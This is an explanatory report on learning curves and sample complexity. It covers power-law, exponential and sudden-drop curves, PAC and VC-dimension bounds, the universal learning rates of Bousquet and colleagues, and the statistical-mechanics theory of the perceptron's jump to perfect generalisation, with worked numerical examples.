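# How test error falls with training-set size, and what sample complexity measures

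## What does a learning curve show, and what does sample complexity count?

In machine learning, a learning curve plots a model's error on new examples against the number of examples in its training set. People use it to judge how much more data would improve the model. Sample complexity is the number of training examples a task requires for that error to fall to a given level. Both ideas are used mainly in supervised learning, in which a program receives examples with the right answers and has to find a rule that also works on new examples.

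*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the vocabulary with papayas. Someone notes the colour and softness of some papayas, tastes each one, and wants to predict from colour and softness alone whether the next will be tasty. The tasted papayas are the training set, and n is their number. "Tasty" and "not tasty" are the two labels, or classes. The source is whatever supplies the papayas, represented by a probability distribution over pairs of input and label, and the learner does not know this distribution. The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner chooses from, such as all rectangles on a chart of colour against softness, where each rectangle predicts "tasty" for every papaya inside it. A task is realizable if some rule in the class makes no errors, and agnostic otherwise.

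Test error is the share of new examples from the same source that the chosen rule gets wrong. Researchers estimate it on a test set, which is a set of examples kept out of training. When the answer is a number or a probability, they use a graded penalty, such as the squared distance from the true value, and call the result test loss. Random guessing among c equally likely classes gives an error of 1 − 1/c. This chance level is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. The error floor is the error that remains however much training data one adds. Two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, so no rule based on those measurements can be right about both. The floor can also come from a hypothesis class that contains no good rule, or from the learning method. Excess error is test error minus the floor.

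An exact result that Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, report shows both kinds of floor at once. The learner is the one-nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an input x belongs to the first class with probability x. The average test error is then

1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)).

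With one training example, the test error is 50%, the chance level. With ten it falls to 34.4%, and it never gets below a third. The best possible rule, which always picks the likelier class, is wrong on a quarter of inputs. A better method could therefore lower the floor of about 33% by up to 8 percentage points or so, and the remaining 25 points come from noise in the task.

The curve itself is an average. Yan, Mohr and Viering, in *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves, write it as

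C(n) = E[R(A(S_n))].

Here S_n is a random training set of n examples, A is the learning algorithm that turns it into a rule, R is the error of that rule on new data, and E is the average over all the training sets the source could supply. Nobody can compute this average for a real source, so Yan and colleagues approximate it with 25 different splits of each dataset into training and held-out parts. If half of all training sets of some size lead to a perfect rule and the other half to guessing between two classes, C(n) is 25%, although no single run has that error. A smooth curve may also be the average of runs in which the error drops abruptly.

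"Learning curve" can also mean a plot of error against training steps. A neural network learns through many small adjustments, or steps, usually over repeated passes through the same data, and engineers track the error as it trains. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, point out that the number of examples stays fixed throughout training, so the plot shows how much a learner can extract from a fixed amount of data. Viering and Loog call this plot a training curve. Each point on a plot of error against training-set size corresponds to the error at the end of a training curve, averaged over training sets of that size.

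Another plot has model size on the horizontal axis. In a worked example by Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, n is fixed and the model is a polynomial with more and more terms. Test error falls, climbs to a peak where the number of adjustable parameters equals the number of examples, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, warns that calling a curve "exponential" means nothing unless one names the quantity on the horizontal axis. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, approaches the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss exponentially fast in the number of steps, but the same model's error may still fall only slowly in the number of examples.

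Psychologists and engineers drew learning curves long before machine learning existed. In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus described how many repetitions it took to memorise strings of meaningless syllables. In 1899, as Novikov recounts, W. Bryan and N. Harter found plateaus in the progress of people learning telegraphic code, and in 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that each doubling of an aircraft factory's total output cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. These curves track practice at a repeated task. Ebbinghaus's learner had to recite the same string he had studied, which Viering and Loog liken to error on the training set. A learning curve in this report's sense measures performance on material the learner has not seen.

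### Four shapes

In a power law, excess error equals a·n^(−b), where a sets the scale and the exponent b determines how fast the error falls. Each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the remaining excess error. In an exponential curve, excess error equals a·e^(−kn), with k a positive constant. Each additional batch of a fixed size removes the same fraction of the remaining excess error, so this error falls far faster than in a power law once n is large. Curves with a sudden transition stay near chance and then drop within a narrow range of n. Non-monotone curves rise over some range of n. The table gives an invented example of each type, for a two-class task with an error floor of zero.

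| Shape | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 400 | n = 800 | n = 1,600 | With both axes logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, 5·n^(−0.5) | 50% | 35% | 25% | 18% | 12.5% | Straight line |
| Exponential, 2^(−n/100) | 50% | 25% | 6.3% | 0.39% | 0.0015% | Bends down ever more steeply |
| Flat, then sudden | 50% | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.1% | Level, then a cliff |
| Non-monotone | 30% | 20% | 38% | 15% | 10% | Falls, climbs to a peak, falls |

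On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios. The logarithm of the power law is log a − b·log n, which is a straight line of slope −b when both axes are logarithmic. The logarithm of the exponential is log a − kn, which is straight only if the error axis is logarithmic and the n axis is linear. A non-zero floor makes either line level off, so the vertical axis should show excess error. If the n axis is logarithmic and the error axis is linear, an exponential curve has a flat stretch followed by a steep fall, which is easy to mistake for a sudden transition.

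Simple learners produce these shapes exactly or nearly so. When two equally common classes lie far apart, the nearest-neighbour method misclassifies a new input only if all n training examples came from the other class. The probability of that is 2^(−n), so the curve is exponential. In the overlapping task above, the same method's excess error shrinks roughly as 1.5/n², a power law, because the examples come from a different source.

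Viering and Loog construct a problem in which test error drops suddenly. Each example has 100 measurements. Ninety-nine are pure noise, and the last is the label (+1 or −1) divided by 100. The learner fits a weighted sum of the measurements to the labels and, when several sets of weights fit equally well, chooses the set with the smallest weights. The correct weights are 100 on the last measurement and zero on the others. With fewer than 100 training examples, the learner can fit the training labels with much smaller weights on the noise, so it chooses those, and they predict poorly on new data. With 100 training examples, there are as many equations as unknown weights, so only the correct weights fit and the error drops.

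A non-negligible minority of learning curves are non-monotone. On 72 carefully chosen datasets, Yan and colleagues found a statistically significant rise in error somewhere along 9.9% of the curves.

### The curve read sideways

The sample complexity n(ε) is the smallest training-set size n at which the error is at most a target ε. A reader can find it on a learning curve by going across from ε on the vertical axis to the curve and reading off n. If ε is below the error floor, no such n exists.

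For a power law the inversion takes one line. Let ε stand for excess error and set a·n^(−b) = ε. Then

n(ε) = (a/ε)^(1/b).

Halving ε multiplies n(ε) by 2^(1/b), so it takes 4 times the data at b = 0.5, 16 times at b = 0.25 and 1,024 times at b = 0.1. Hestness and colleagues, whose measurements Viering and Loog review, found exponents b between about 0.07 and 0.35 for neural networks in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Halving the excess error takes about 7 times the data at b = 0.35 and about 20,000 times at b = 0.07.

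So a power law has no single sample complexity. The one in the table reaches 10% error at 2,500 examples, 5% at 10,000 and 1% at 250,000, and none of these is a better choice than the others for the point at which the task "is learned". The choice of target matters much less for the exponential curve in the table, since each halving of the error takes another 100 examples. That curve reaches 1% error at 665 examples and 0.1% at 997. The choice hardly matters for the sudden transition, where targets of 40%, 10% and 2% all fall between 400 and 800 examples, so it is natural to speak of *the* number of examples the task needs.

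If a learning curve is non-monotone, the "smallest" n that meets a target error is ambiguous, because error can rise above the target again as n grows. In the last row of the table, error falls below 25% by n = 200 but is back up to 38% by n = 400. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David avoid this problem by requiring error to meet the target at every larger n as well, which would put the sample complexity for this curve above 400.

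### Three uses of the term

In learning theory, sample complexity is usually a worst-case guarantee for a hypothesis class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define it for the realizable case, where some rule in the class makes no errors. It is the smallest number of examples with which some learner reaches error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every such data source. The δ allows for an unlucky training set, such as one that repeats the same example many times. For yes-or-no labels, the guarantee depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. The target error is a matter of convention, and the lecture notes *COCO 24 Learning* fix it at 1/3.

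In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) object that such a guarantee bounds only the upper envelope of the learning curves of all possible sources, while anyone who trains a model has one source and sees one curve. The envelope and the individual curves can differ in shape. Suppose that a source contains one rare kind of input, with probability p, and that the learner gets it wrong until an example appears in the training set. The average error is p(1 − p)^n, which falls exponentially for any fixed p. But the worst source for each n has p = 1/(n + 1), and its error is about 1/(2.7n). The envelope of all these exponential curves is therefore a power law with exponent 1. No single source follows it, because the worst source changes with n. The distinction also matters for proofs that learning is slow. As *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026)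 explains, a worst-case proof may pick a new source at each n, whereas a proof about individual curves must give one source that stays hard at infinitely many n.

Sample complexity can also mean the smallest number of examples from which any method could learn a given source, however long it computes. A program with the right rule built in would need no examples, so this definition should assume that the learner knows a list of possible rules but not which one the source follows. If the list holds 1,024 equally likely rules and labels are yes or no, no method can be guaranteed to identify the rule from fewer than ten examples, because each label is only guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining rules. Such a lower bound doesn't show whether a practical method comes close to it. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, make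 this criticism of earlier lower bounds for layered tasks, which leave open how well networks trained by gradient descent perform.

Their own number is a third kind, a threshold measured for one type of trained model. They train networks on the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial classification task in which labels generate inputs through several layers of random substitution rules. They define sample complexity as the size of the smallest training set that brings test error below a tenth of the chance level, or below 9% with ten classes. The curves of their deep networks are S-shaped, so a somewhat different cut-off would give much the same answer. For networks with only two layers, they use a looser cut-off of 0.7 of the chance level, or 63% with ten classes. Comparing the two numbers directly therefore understates how much more data the shallow networks need.

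A measured threshold also depends on how the model was set up. Cagnetta and colleagues kept the deep architecture but trained it in the "lazy" regime, in which a network's internal features hardly change. The number of examples needed then grew exponentially with input length instead of as a power of it.

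## How many examples are guaranteed to be enough?

The worst-case guarantee for a hypothesis class comes from the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, which goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974 and Leslie Valiant in 1984. "Approximately" refers to the target error ε, and "probably" to the probability, at least 1 − δ, of meeting it. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, Hanneke (2015) lets the learner return a rule from outside the class, which reduces the number of examples needed even though the true rule is inside the class.

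### A finite list of rules

Suppose the class H contains a finite number |H| of rules, one of which is correct on every input. The simplest learner returns any rule that makes no mistakes on the training set, a method called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The rules it can choose from form the version space.

The learner can fail only if a bad rule, one with error above ε, is still in the version space after n examples. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε. The examples are independent, so it gets all n of them right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−εn). Setting this to δ or less and solving for n gives

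n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For a class of 2^20 rules, about a million, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 3.00, so 1,686 examples are enough. Doubling the size of the class adds only 69 examples, and cutting the risk of failure a hundredfold, to 0.0005, adds 461. Improving accuracy has a larger effect, since halving ε doubles the total.

The bound is loose because it treats every bad rule as if its error were barely above ε. If every wrong rule in the list were wrong on half of all inputs, the same argument would give a bound of only 25 examples. Counting the surviving rules separately at each level of error tightens the bound and can reveal sudden transitions, as the next section explains.

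Hanneke also cites a proof by Blumer and colleagues that, for any class of at least three rules, no method can give the guarantee with fewer than (1 − ε)/ε · ln(1/δ) examples, which is 297 here. The limit exists because two rules may disagree only on a kind of input that occurs slightly more than 1% of the time, and a training set of 297 examples contains no such input about one time in twenty.

### Infinitely many rules

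There are infinitely many rectangles on the papaya chart, so ln|H| is infinite and the bound is useless. But most of these rectangles can't be distinguished by how they label a training set. A useful bound depends instead on the number of different ways the class can label n points. The VC dimension d, which is the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way, limits this number.

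A threshold rule on a line answers "yes" from some point upward. It can label a single point either way, but given two points, it can never answer "yes" to the left one and "no" to the right one, so d = 1. If four points are arranged in a diamond, a rectangle can pick out any subset of them. With five points, a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest must also contain the remaining one, so d = 4 for rectangles.

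Once n exceeds d, the number of labellings is at most (en/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. On 100 points, rectangles can produce at most about 21 million of the 10^30 conceivable labellings. The logarithm of this count, roughly d·ln(n/d), takes over the role of ln|H|. In the version that Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, quotes, with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in the version space has an error of at most

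2(d·log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)) / n.

For rectangles, with ε and δ as before, about 12,300 examples bring this below 1%. The lower limit is still 297, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about 40. If d is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every source.

Leaving logarithms aside, the best guarantee for realizable tasks falls as d/n. For agnostic tasks, where no rule in the class is perfect, the excess error over the best rule falls as √(d/n). Noise causes the difference. When one rule is perfect, a learner can discard any other rule at its first mistake, but choosing between two imperfect rules is like working out which way a coin is biased. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) uses a standard lemma on this problem. If a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, identifying that side with at most a 1% risk of error takes at least 32 tosses. If it lands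 on that side only 51% of the time, the margin over 50% is a tenth as large and the minimum is about 3,160 tosses, roughly a hundred times as many. Halving the excess error therefore doubles the data requirement in the realizable case and quadruples it in the agnostic case. As power laws, these guarantees have exponents of 1 and 0.5.

### The search for an optimal learner

For realizable tasks, the classical analysis of ERM gives a sample complexity of order (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε. The best lower bound for arbitrary learners is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. The two differ by a factor of up to ln(1/ε), which is about 4.6 at an error of 1%, and this gap remained for more than thirty years.

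A better analysis of ERM could not have removed the logarithmic factor. In one example, 100 equally likely inputs all have the true label "no", and the class consists of rules that label at most one input "yes". An unlucky choice from the version space labels an unseen input "yes", so its error stays at 1% until all 100 inputs have appeared, which takes 519 examples on average. With k inputs it takes about k·ln k examples, which is where the logarithm comes from. Larsen (2022) notes in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that for some classes, every learner that returns a rule from the class needs more examples by this factor.

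A majority vote can avoid the logarithm because the vote need not match any single rule in the class. Suppose one rule, h, is trained without a certain block of data, and another, g, is trained with it. If h has a large error, the block contains many examples that h gets wrong. Since g was trained on those examples and gets them all right, it seldom errs on new inputs where h errs. Hans Simon used this argument in 2015 with separate training sets and almost removed the logarithm. Hanneke removed it completely in a 2016 journal paper by letting the training subsets overlap heavily, so that each voter trains on more data.

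Hanneke's method needs about n^0.79 voters, or 57,000 for a million examples. Larsen then proved that bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, is also optimal. Bagging draws random samples from the training data with replacement, trains a voter on each, and takes a vote. For a million examples and δ = 0.05, Larsen's theorem requires 316 voters, each trained on a sample as small as 2% of the data. Høgsgaard's learner runs ERM on only 550d examples at a time, which is 2,200 for rectangles.

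The simplest voting scheme has three voters. Split the training set into three equal blocks, find a consistent rule for each, and take the majority. In 2024 Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that this is optimal for the average error and conjectured that it also gives the optimal PAC guarantee. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture in June 2026. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three rules are wrong, so its error is at most the sum of the three pairwise overlaps. The hard part of the proof is to show that, for independent blocks, these overlaps are small with high probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

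10^7 · (d + ln(1/δ)) / n.

"Optimal" here describes how the requirement scales. For rectangles, with an error of 1% and δ = 0.05, this formula gives about 7 billion examples, while the older ERM bound gives 12,300. The new bound is smaller only when n has more than two million digits. The constant probably reflects the proof technique far more than the behaviour of three voters, but the theorem still doesn't show how much data is needed in practice.

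Agnostic tasks needed no such search because, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), Talagrand's 1994 work on random fluctuations already showed that plain ERM achieves the optimal order, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². However, Hanneke and Xu (2025) note in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* that ERM is no longer optimal once the bound accounts for the best rule's error.

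### One source at a time

All these guarantees describe only the upper envelope of the learning curves, which can be a power law although every curve beneath it is exponential. Finite classes behave in this way. For the PAC guarantee, ε is free to change with n. Solving for it gives ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n, which falls as 1/n. A fixed source, however, gives each rule on the list a fixed error. Call the smallest error above zero ε₀. Once the training set has ruled out every rule with an error of ε₀ or more, only perfect rules remain, so the average test error is at most

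|H|·(1 − ε₀)^n,

and this falls exponentially. As Bousquet and colleagues point out, an experimenter who wanted to observe the PAC rate would have to measure curves for many sources and throw away all but the worst result at each n. Cohn and Tesauro found in experiments in the early 1990s that error can fall much faster than PAC theory predicts.

Bousquet and colleagues therefore ask for a weaker guarantee, which they call universal. A class is learnable at rate R if there is a single learning algorithm whose average error, for every realizable source, is at most C·R(cn) for all n, where C and c are positive constants that may depend on the source. Their main theorem is that, under some technical conditions, every class of at least three rules has one of exactly three optimal rates: exponential, 1/n, or arbitrarily slow.

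A finite class has an exponential rate, by the argument above. Thresholds on a line have the rate 1/n. After n examples, the learner knows only that the true threshold lies between the highest input labeled "no" and the lowest labeled "yes". If inputs are spread evenly and the learner guesses the midpoint of this gap, its average error is about 1/(2n). Every learner has some source on which its error is at least a constant times 1/n for infinitely many n.

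For the class of all measurable functions, which in practice means all rules, every learner's error falls arbitrarily slowly on some sources. Some learners have error that tends to zero on every realizable source, but for any learner and any sequence R(n) that tends to zero, some source keeps the error above R(n) at infinitely many n. This happens because the labels already seen don't constrain the label of an unseen input, and for any sample size, some source spreads its probability so thinly over rare inputs that a large share of it remains unseen.

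A game separates the exponential classes from the rest. In each round, an adversary names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary announces the true label. Some rule in the class must fit all the labels announced so far. A Littlestone tree is a plan for the adversary that specifies the next input after every possible sequence of labels, and every path through it fits some rule in the class. If the tree is infinite, the adversary can make the learner wrong in every round, forever. Thresholds on a line have an infinite Littlestone tree. The adversary names the midpoint of the interval where the threshold may still lie, declares the prediction wrong, and repeats this with the remaining half.

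Thresholds restricted to whole numbers have no infinite tree. A learner can answer "no" until its first mistake, at some number k. The threshold is then at most k, which leaves finitely many possibilities. The adversary can make k as large as it likes, so no single limit on the number of mistakes holds for every game, but the learner makes only finitely many in each game.

Bousquet and colleagues derive a learning rate from this. If the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, a strategy exists that makes finitely many mistakes on any sequence. On random data from a fixed source, the rule it produces therefore has zero error with probability, say, three quarters after some number b of examples. The learner splits its n training examples into batches of size b, runs the strategy on each, and takes a majority vote of the resulting rules. The vote can be wrong only if at least half of the rules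 have nonzero error, and the probability of this falls exponentially with n/b. Since b is not known in advance, the learner must also estimate a suitable batch size from the data.

A class with an infinite Littlestone tree has rate 1/n if it has no infinite "VCL" tree, and arbitrarily slow rates if it has one. In a VCL tree, the adversary names one point in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on, and each group can take every possible labelling. If there is no infinite VCL tree, the learner can eventually exclude some pattern of labels on groups of k points, and from then on the class behaves like one with a VC dimension below k.

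VC dimension alone does not determine the optimal rate for a fixed source. Thresholds on a line and thresholds on whole numbers both have d = 1, but the rate is 1/n for the first and exponential for the second. A class can even have infinite VC dimension, and so no PAC guarantee, while error falls exponentially for every source. In an example from Bousquet and colleagues, the inputs are split into separate blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more, and each rule labels some subset of a single block "yes". The first "yes" in the training set identifies the block, which leaves a finite number of possible rules. But Antos and Lugosi showed in 1998 that for every d there is a class in which every learner has some fixed source where its error is close to d/(2n), or higher, at infinitely many n. For those classes, the worst-case rate also describes some individual curves fairly well.

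### Learners that only fit the data, and noisy labels

The optimal rates require specially designed learners. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, studied learners that may return any rule in the version space, including the worst one. For realizable tasks that ERM can learn, they found four possible rates: exponential, 1/n, log(n)/n and arbitrarily slow. Only finite classes keep the exponential rate.

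Threshold rules on whole numbers, which answer "yes" from some number upward, show how an ERM learner can lose an exponential rate. The theory also counts a source as realizable if rules in the class get arbitrarily close to zero error, so the true label may be "no" for every number. An ERM learner can then put the threshold just above the largest number in its training set and be wrong about everything beyond it. For some sources, this error shrinks only as 1/n. A learner that answers "no" until it has seen a "yes" makes no errors on such a source. The choice among rules that fit the training set perfectly can therefore change the curve from an exponential to a power law.

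Hanneke and Moran extended the theory of optimal rates to agnostic tasks in January 2026. Finite classes again have the rate e^(−n). Infinite classes without an infinite Littlestone tree have the almost exponential rate e^(−o(n)), where o(n) is any quantity that grows more slowly than n. A learner can achieve a rate such as e^(−n/ln n), but no learner achieves a true exponential on every source. Classes with an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree have the rate o(n^(−1/2)). On every source, their excess error eventually becomes negligible compared with 1/√n, but no specific faster rate, such as n^(−0.51), holds for all sources. The remaining classes have arbitrarily slow rates.

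The exponential rate is lost because noisy labels can match a wrong rule. For every infinite class, there is an infinite sequence of inputs such that, for each input, some rule in the class matches the true labels on all earlier inputs but errs on this one. Suppose each input in the sequence is half as likely as the one before, and noise flips some fraction of the labels. By chance, the flips may make all the training labels from the i-th input onward agree with the wrong rule, and then no learner can detect the error. The probability of this falls exponentially with the number of training examples drawn from these inputs. As the total number of examples n grows, we can choose a larger i, so that these inputs make up a smaller share of the examples. The error therefore falls more slowly than any fixed exponential.

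Hanneke and Xu found that ERM on agnostic tasks has three possible rates. Which one applies depends only on whether the class is finite and whether its VC dimension is finite. The table applies the four theories to specific classes.

| Class | Best learner, realizable | ERM, realizable | Best learner, agnostic | ERM, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite list of at least three rules | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
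| Thresholds on whole numbers | e^(−n) | 1/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| "Yes" to exactly one whole number | e^(−n) | log(n)/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Thresholds on a line | 1/n | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Straight-line boundaries in a plane | 1/n | log(n)/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| All rules on whole numbers | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

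### Where the decay begins

A universal rate fixes the eventual shape of a curve but not its position. For the earlier class of 2^20 rules, if the smallest non-zero error ε₀ is 5%, the bound 2^20 · 0.95^n drops below 1 at n = 271 and reaches 0.01% at n = 450. If ε₀ is 0.1%, the corresponding bound stays above 1, where it is uninformative, until n is about 13,900. The theory classes both curves as exponential, and someone who doesn't know the source cannot tell which applies. A researcher who stops at 10,000 examples may never see the exponential part of the second. The PAC bound, by contrast, gives a number of examples in advance, but that number is often far larger than the particular source requires.

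Hanneke and Xu derive constants for ERM on realizable tasks that do not depend on the source, but these hold only once n is large enough. Brukhim, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Marginal-Nonuniform Multiclass Learning*, let the constants depend on the input distribution but not on the true rule. They again find exponential, 1/n and arbitrarily slow rates, for any number of classes. A user who knew the input distribution would have a guarantee for every possible true rule, but real input distributions are rarely known that well.

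The list of rates also does not include an exponent such as 0.1, although measured exponents for language models can be that small. Such a curve is still possible under the theory, because a class with arbitrarily slow rates can contain a source whose error falls as n^(−0.1), but the theorem does not explain why the exponent would have that value. A class with a faster rate can produce a similar curve over the whole range that anyone measures, with the faster decay starting later. The short list does not apply to every kind of test loss, either. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) cites a proof that infinitely many universal rates are possible when the answer is a number and the penalty is the absolute distance from the truth. Language models are usually scored with a graded penalty as well, so a theorem about the share of wrong yes-or-no answers does not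 directly constrain their curves.

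## How can test error drop suddenly to zero?

Around 1990, physicists found learning curves in which test error drops from a high value to zero at one particular training-set size. They studied the perceptron, which multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "yes" if the sum is not negative. Gardner and Derrida (1989), Györgyi (1990), and Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, all found this sudden drop when the weights can only be +1 or −1. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, developed a fuller theory, in which the training-set size n generally has to grow in proportion to N for a given drop in error.

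The finite-class bound falls smoothly as 1/n, so it cannot produce a sudden drop. In the mid-1990s, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues showed in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* that a more careful version of the bound can produce one. Their argument avoids the unproved steps in the physicists' calculations.

### Sorting the rules by their true error

Suppose a perceptron with 1,000 weights of ±1, the "teacher", labels the training examples, and a learner has to find its weights. There are 2^1000 candidates. If inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, two perceptrons disagree on a share of inputs equal to the angle between their weight vectors divided by π. A candidate with k wrong weights out of N therefore has an error of

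ε = (1/π)·arccos(1 − 2k/N).

The number of such candidates is the binomial coefficient "N choose k". Haussler and colleagues call the set of all rules with the same true error a shell. A rule with error ε fits n random examples with probability (1 − ε)^n, so in a shell of Q rules, an average of Q·(1 − ε)^n fit all the examples. If these averages add up to at most δ over all shells with error above some level, then with probability at least 1 − δ every rule in the version space has error at or below that level. The finite-class bound comes from the same calculation without grouping the bad rules by error.

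| Wrong weights | True error | Rules in the shell | Average survivors, n = 1,200 | Average survivors, n = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1,000 | 3 × 10^(−8) | 6 × 10^(−11) |
| 50 | 14% | 10^85 | 16,000 | 10^(−16) |
| 200 | 30% | 7 × 10^215 | 3 × 10^33 | 10^(−12) |
| 500 | 50% | 3 × 10^299 | 10^(−62) | 10^(−152) |

The largest shell empties early because its rules are wrong half the time. By 1,200 examples, the shell nearest the teacher is empty too, because it had only 1,000 rules to begin with. The remaining rules lie in a band between these shells, where rules are accurate enough to survive for a while and numerous enough that many still do. After another 300 examples, at n = 1,500, the average number of wrong survivors over all shells is below one millionth, so the learner has almost certainly found the teacher. The finite-class bound requires about 34,600 examples to guarantee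 this with 95% probability.

### Entropy against energy

The logarithm of the average number of survivors in a shell, divided by N, is

s(ε) + α·ln(1 − ε),

where s(ε) = (ln Q)/N and α = n/N is the number of examples per weight. In terms borrowed from physics, s(ε) is the entropy, which measures how many rules have error ε, and −α·ln(1 − ε) is the energy, which measures how thoroughly the examples eliminate them. With 10,000 weights, an entropy just 0.01 above the energy means e^100 survivors on average, and an entropy 0.01 below it means e^(−100). For large N, all that matters is which of the two is larger. The largest error at which the two curves cross, called the rightmost crossing, is then an upper bound on the error of every rule that fits the training set.

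The energy starts at zero and rises almost linearly with ε, with slope α, so more data makes it steeper. The finite-class bound amounts to assuming that every shell holds all 2^N rules, which makes the entropy flat at ln 2. The point where the energy crosses the entropy then moves smoothly to the left as α grows, and the bound on ε is 1 − 2^(−1/α). For large α this is about 0.69/α, a power law with exponent 1.

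The entropy of the ±1 perceptron is a hump instead. It is zero at ε = 0, peaks at 50% error, and is very shallow near zero, where there are few rules. As the energy line steepens, its crossing with the hump moves over the top and down the left side. At α = 1.448 the line just touches the hump, at an error of about 25%. Any steeper line lies above the hump and meets it only at zero error.

| Examples per weight, α | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
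|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error bound, flat entropy | 50% | 44% | 39% | 37% | 21% | 11% | 5.6% |
| Error bound, entropy of the ±1 perceptron | 50% | 43% | 32% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Other entropy curves give other learning curves. If the entropy is high enough close to zero error, the crossing stops there, and the bound jumps to a small error instead of to zero. An entropy curve with two humps can give two separate drops. A small hump between two larger ones may have no visible effect on the learning curve, which Haussler and colleagues call shadowing. This happens when the examples needed to rule out the high-error hypotheses are also enough to rule out those with intermediate error.

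An upper bound on test error can jump even when the error itself does not. Haussler and colleagues partly address this concern. For a wide range of entropy curves, they construct a class in which the test error of the worst surviving rule follows a curve of much the same shape as the bound, including the jumps. This shows that no better general bound is possible from the entropy alone, but it does not establish what happens in any other class.

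### Where the perceptron's transition lies

Other methods can also locate the jump for the ±1 perceptron. Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, proved rigorously that the teacher is almost certainly the only consistent rule at α = 2.082. Lyuu and Rivin (1992), in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, lowered the figure to 1.448, which the shell bound also gives. They also showed that below 1.448 the average number of wrong rules consistent with the examples grows exponentially with N, so no argument based on that average can give a lower figure.

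The true transition comes earlier because a few training sets with many survivors can inflate the average. This happens because similar perceptrons tend to survive or fail together. If one training set in a thousand leaves a million wrong rules and the others leave none, the average is 1,000. Physicists therefore average the logarithm of the number of survivors, which rare training sets hardly affect. They use the replica method, which derives this average from the averages of powers of the number. The method swaps the order of two limits, a step nobody could justify rigorously at the time.

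Replica calculations put the transition at α = 1.245, and Haussler and colleagues report that exhaustive computer searches of perceptrons with up to 32 weights fit this picture. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many perceptrons fit the training examples below 1.245, and only the teacher does above it. In *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the replica formula for the best achievable error. They evaluated it numerically and place the jump at about 1.249. For 1,000 weights, the two figures differ by four examples, whereas the bound of 1.448 is about 200 examples too high. Known efficient algorithms need more data than the 1.249 threshold.

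The jump also has a counterpart in training. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) describes a perceptron trained by random changes to its weights, with so much noise that it often accepts changes for the worse. Perfect generalisation becomes the favoured state at a training-set size of 1.69, in units that allow for the noise. But a poor state remains stable against small changes until 2.08, much as water can stay liquid below its freezing point, so a learner can get stuck in it between these two sizes.

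### Why some curves stay at chance until the drop

The ±1 teacher's weights hold N bits of information and each label supplies at most one bit, so no learner could be sure of identifying the teacher from fewer than N examples. The perceptron needs about 25% more than this minimum because the early examples already reveal something about the weights. This makes later labels partly predictable, so they each supply less than one bit.

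Barbier and colleagues also studied the "symmetric door", a rule that can be learned from the minimum number of examples. It outputs "yes" when the weighted sum is far from zero in either direction, with the cut-off set so that half of all inputs get a "yes". The best achievable error stays at chance until α = 1 and then drops to zero.

Niles-Weed and Zadik (2021), in *It was "all" for "nothing"*, proved that for a family of tasks, test error must stay at chance until late in training-set size because learning then succeeds with barely enough labels to identify the rule. If identifying a rule takes 1,000 bits and slightly more than 1,000 labels are enough, nearly every label must supply a full bit. A label does so only if its two possible values are equally likely to someone who has seen the earlier examples, so nobody could have predicted those labels better than chance.

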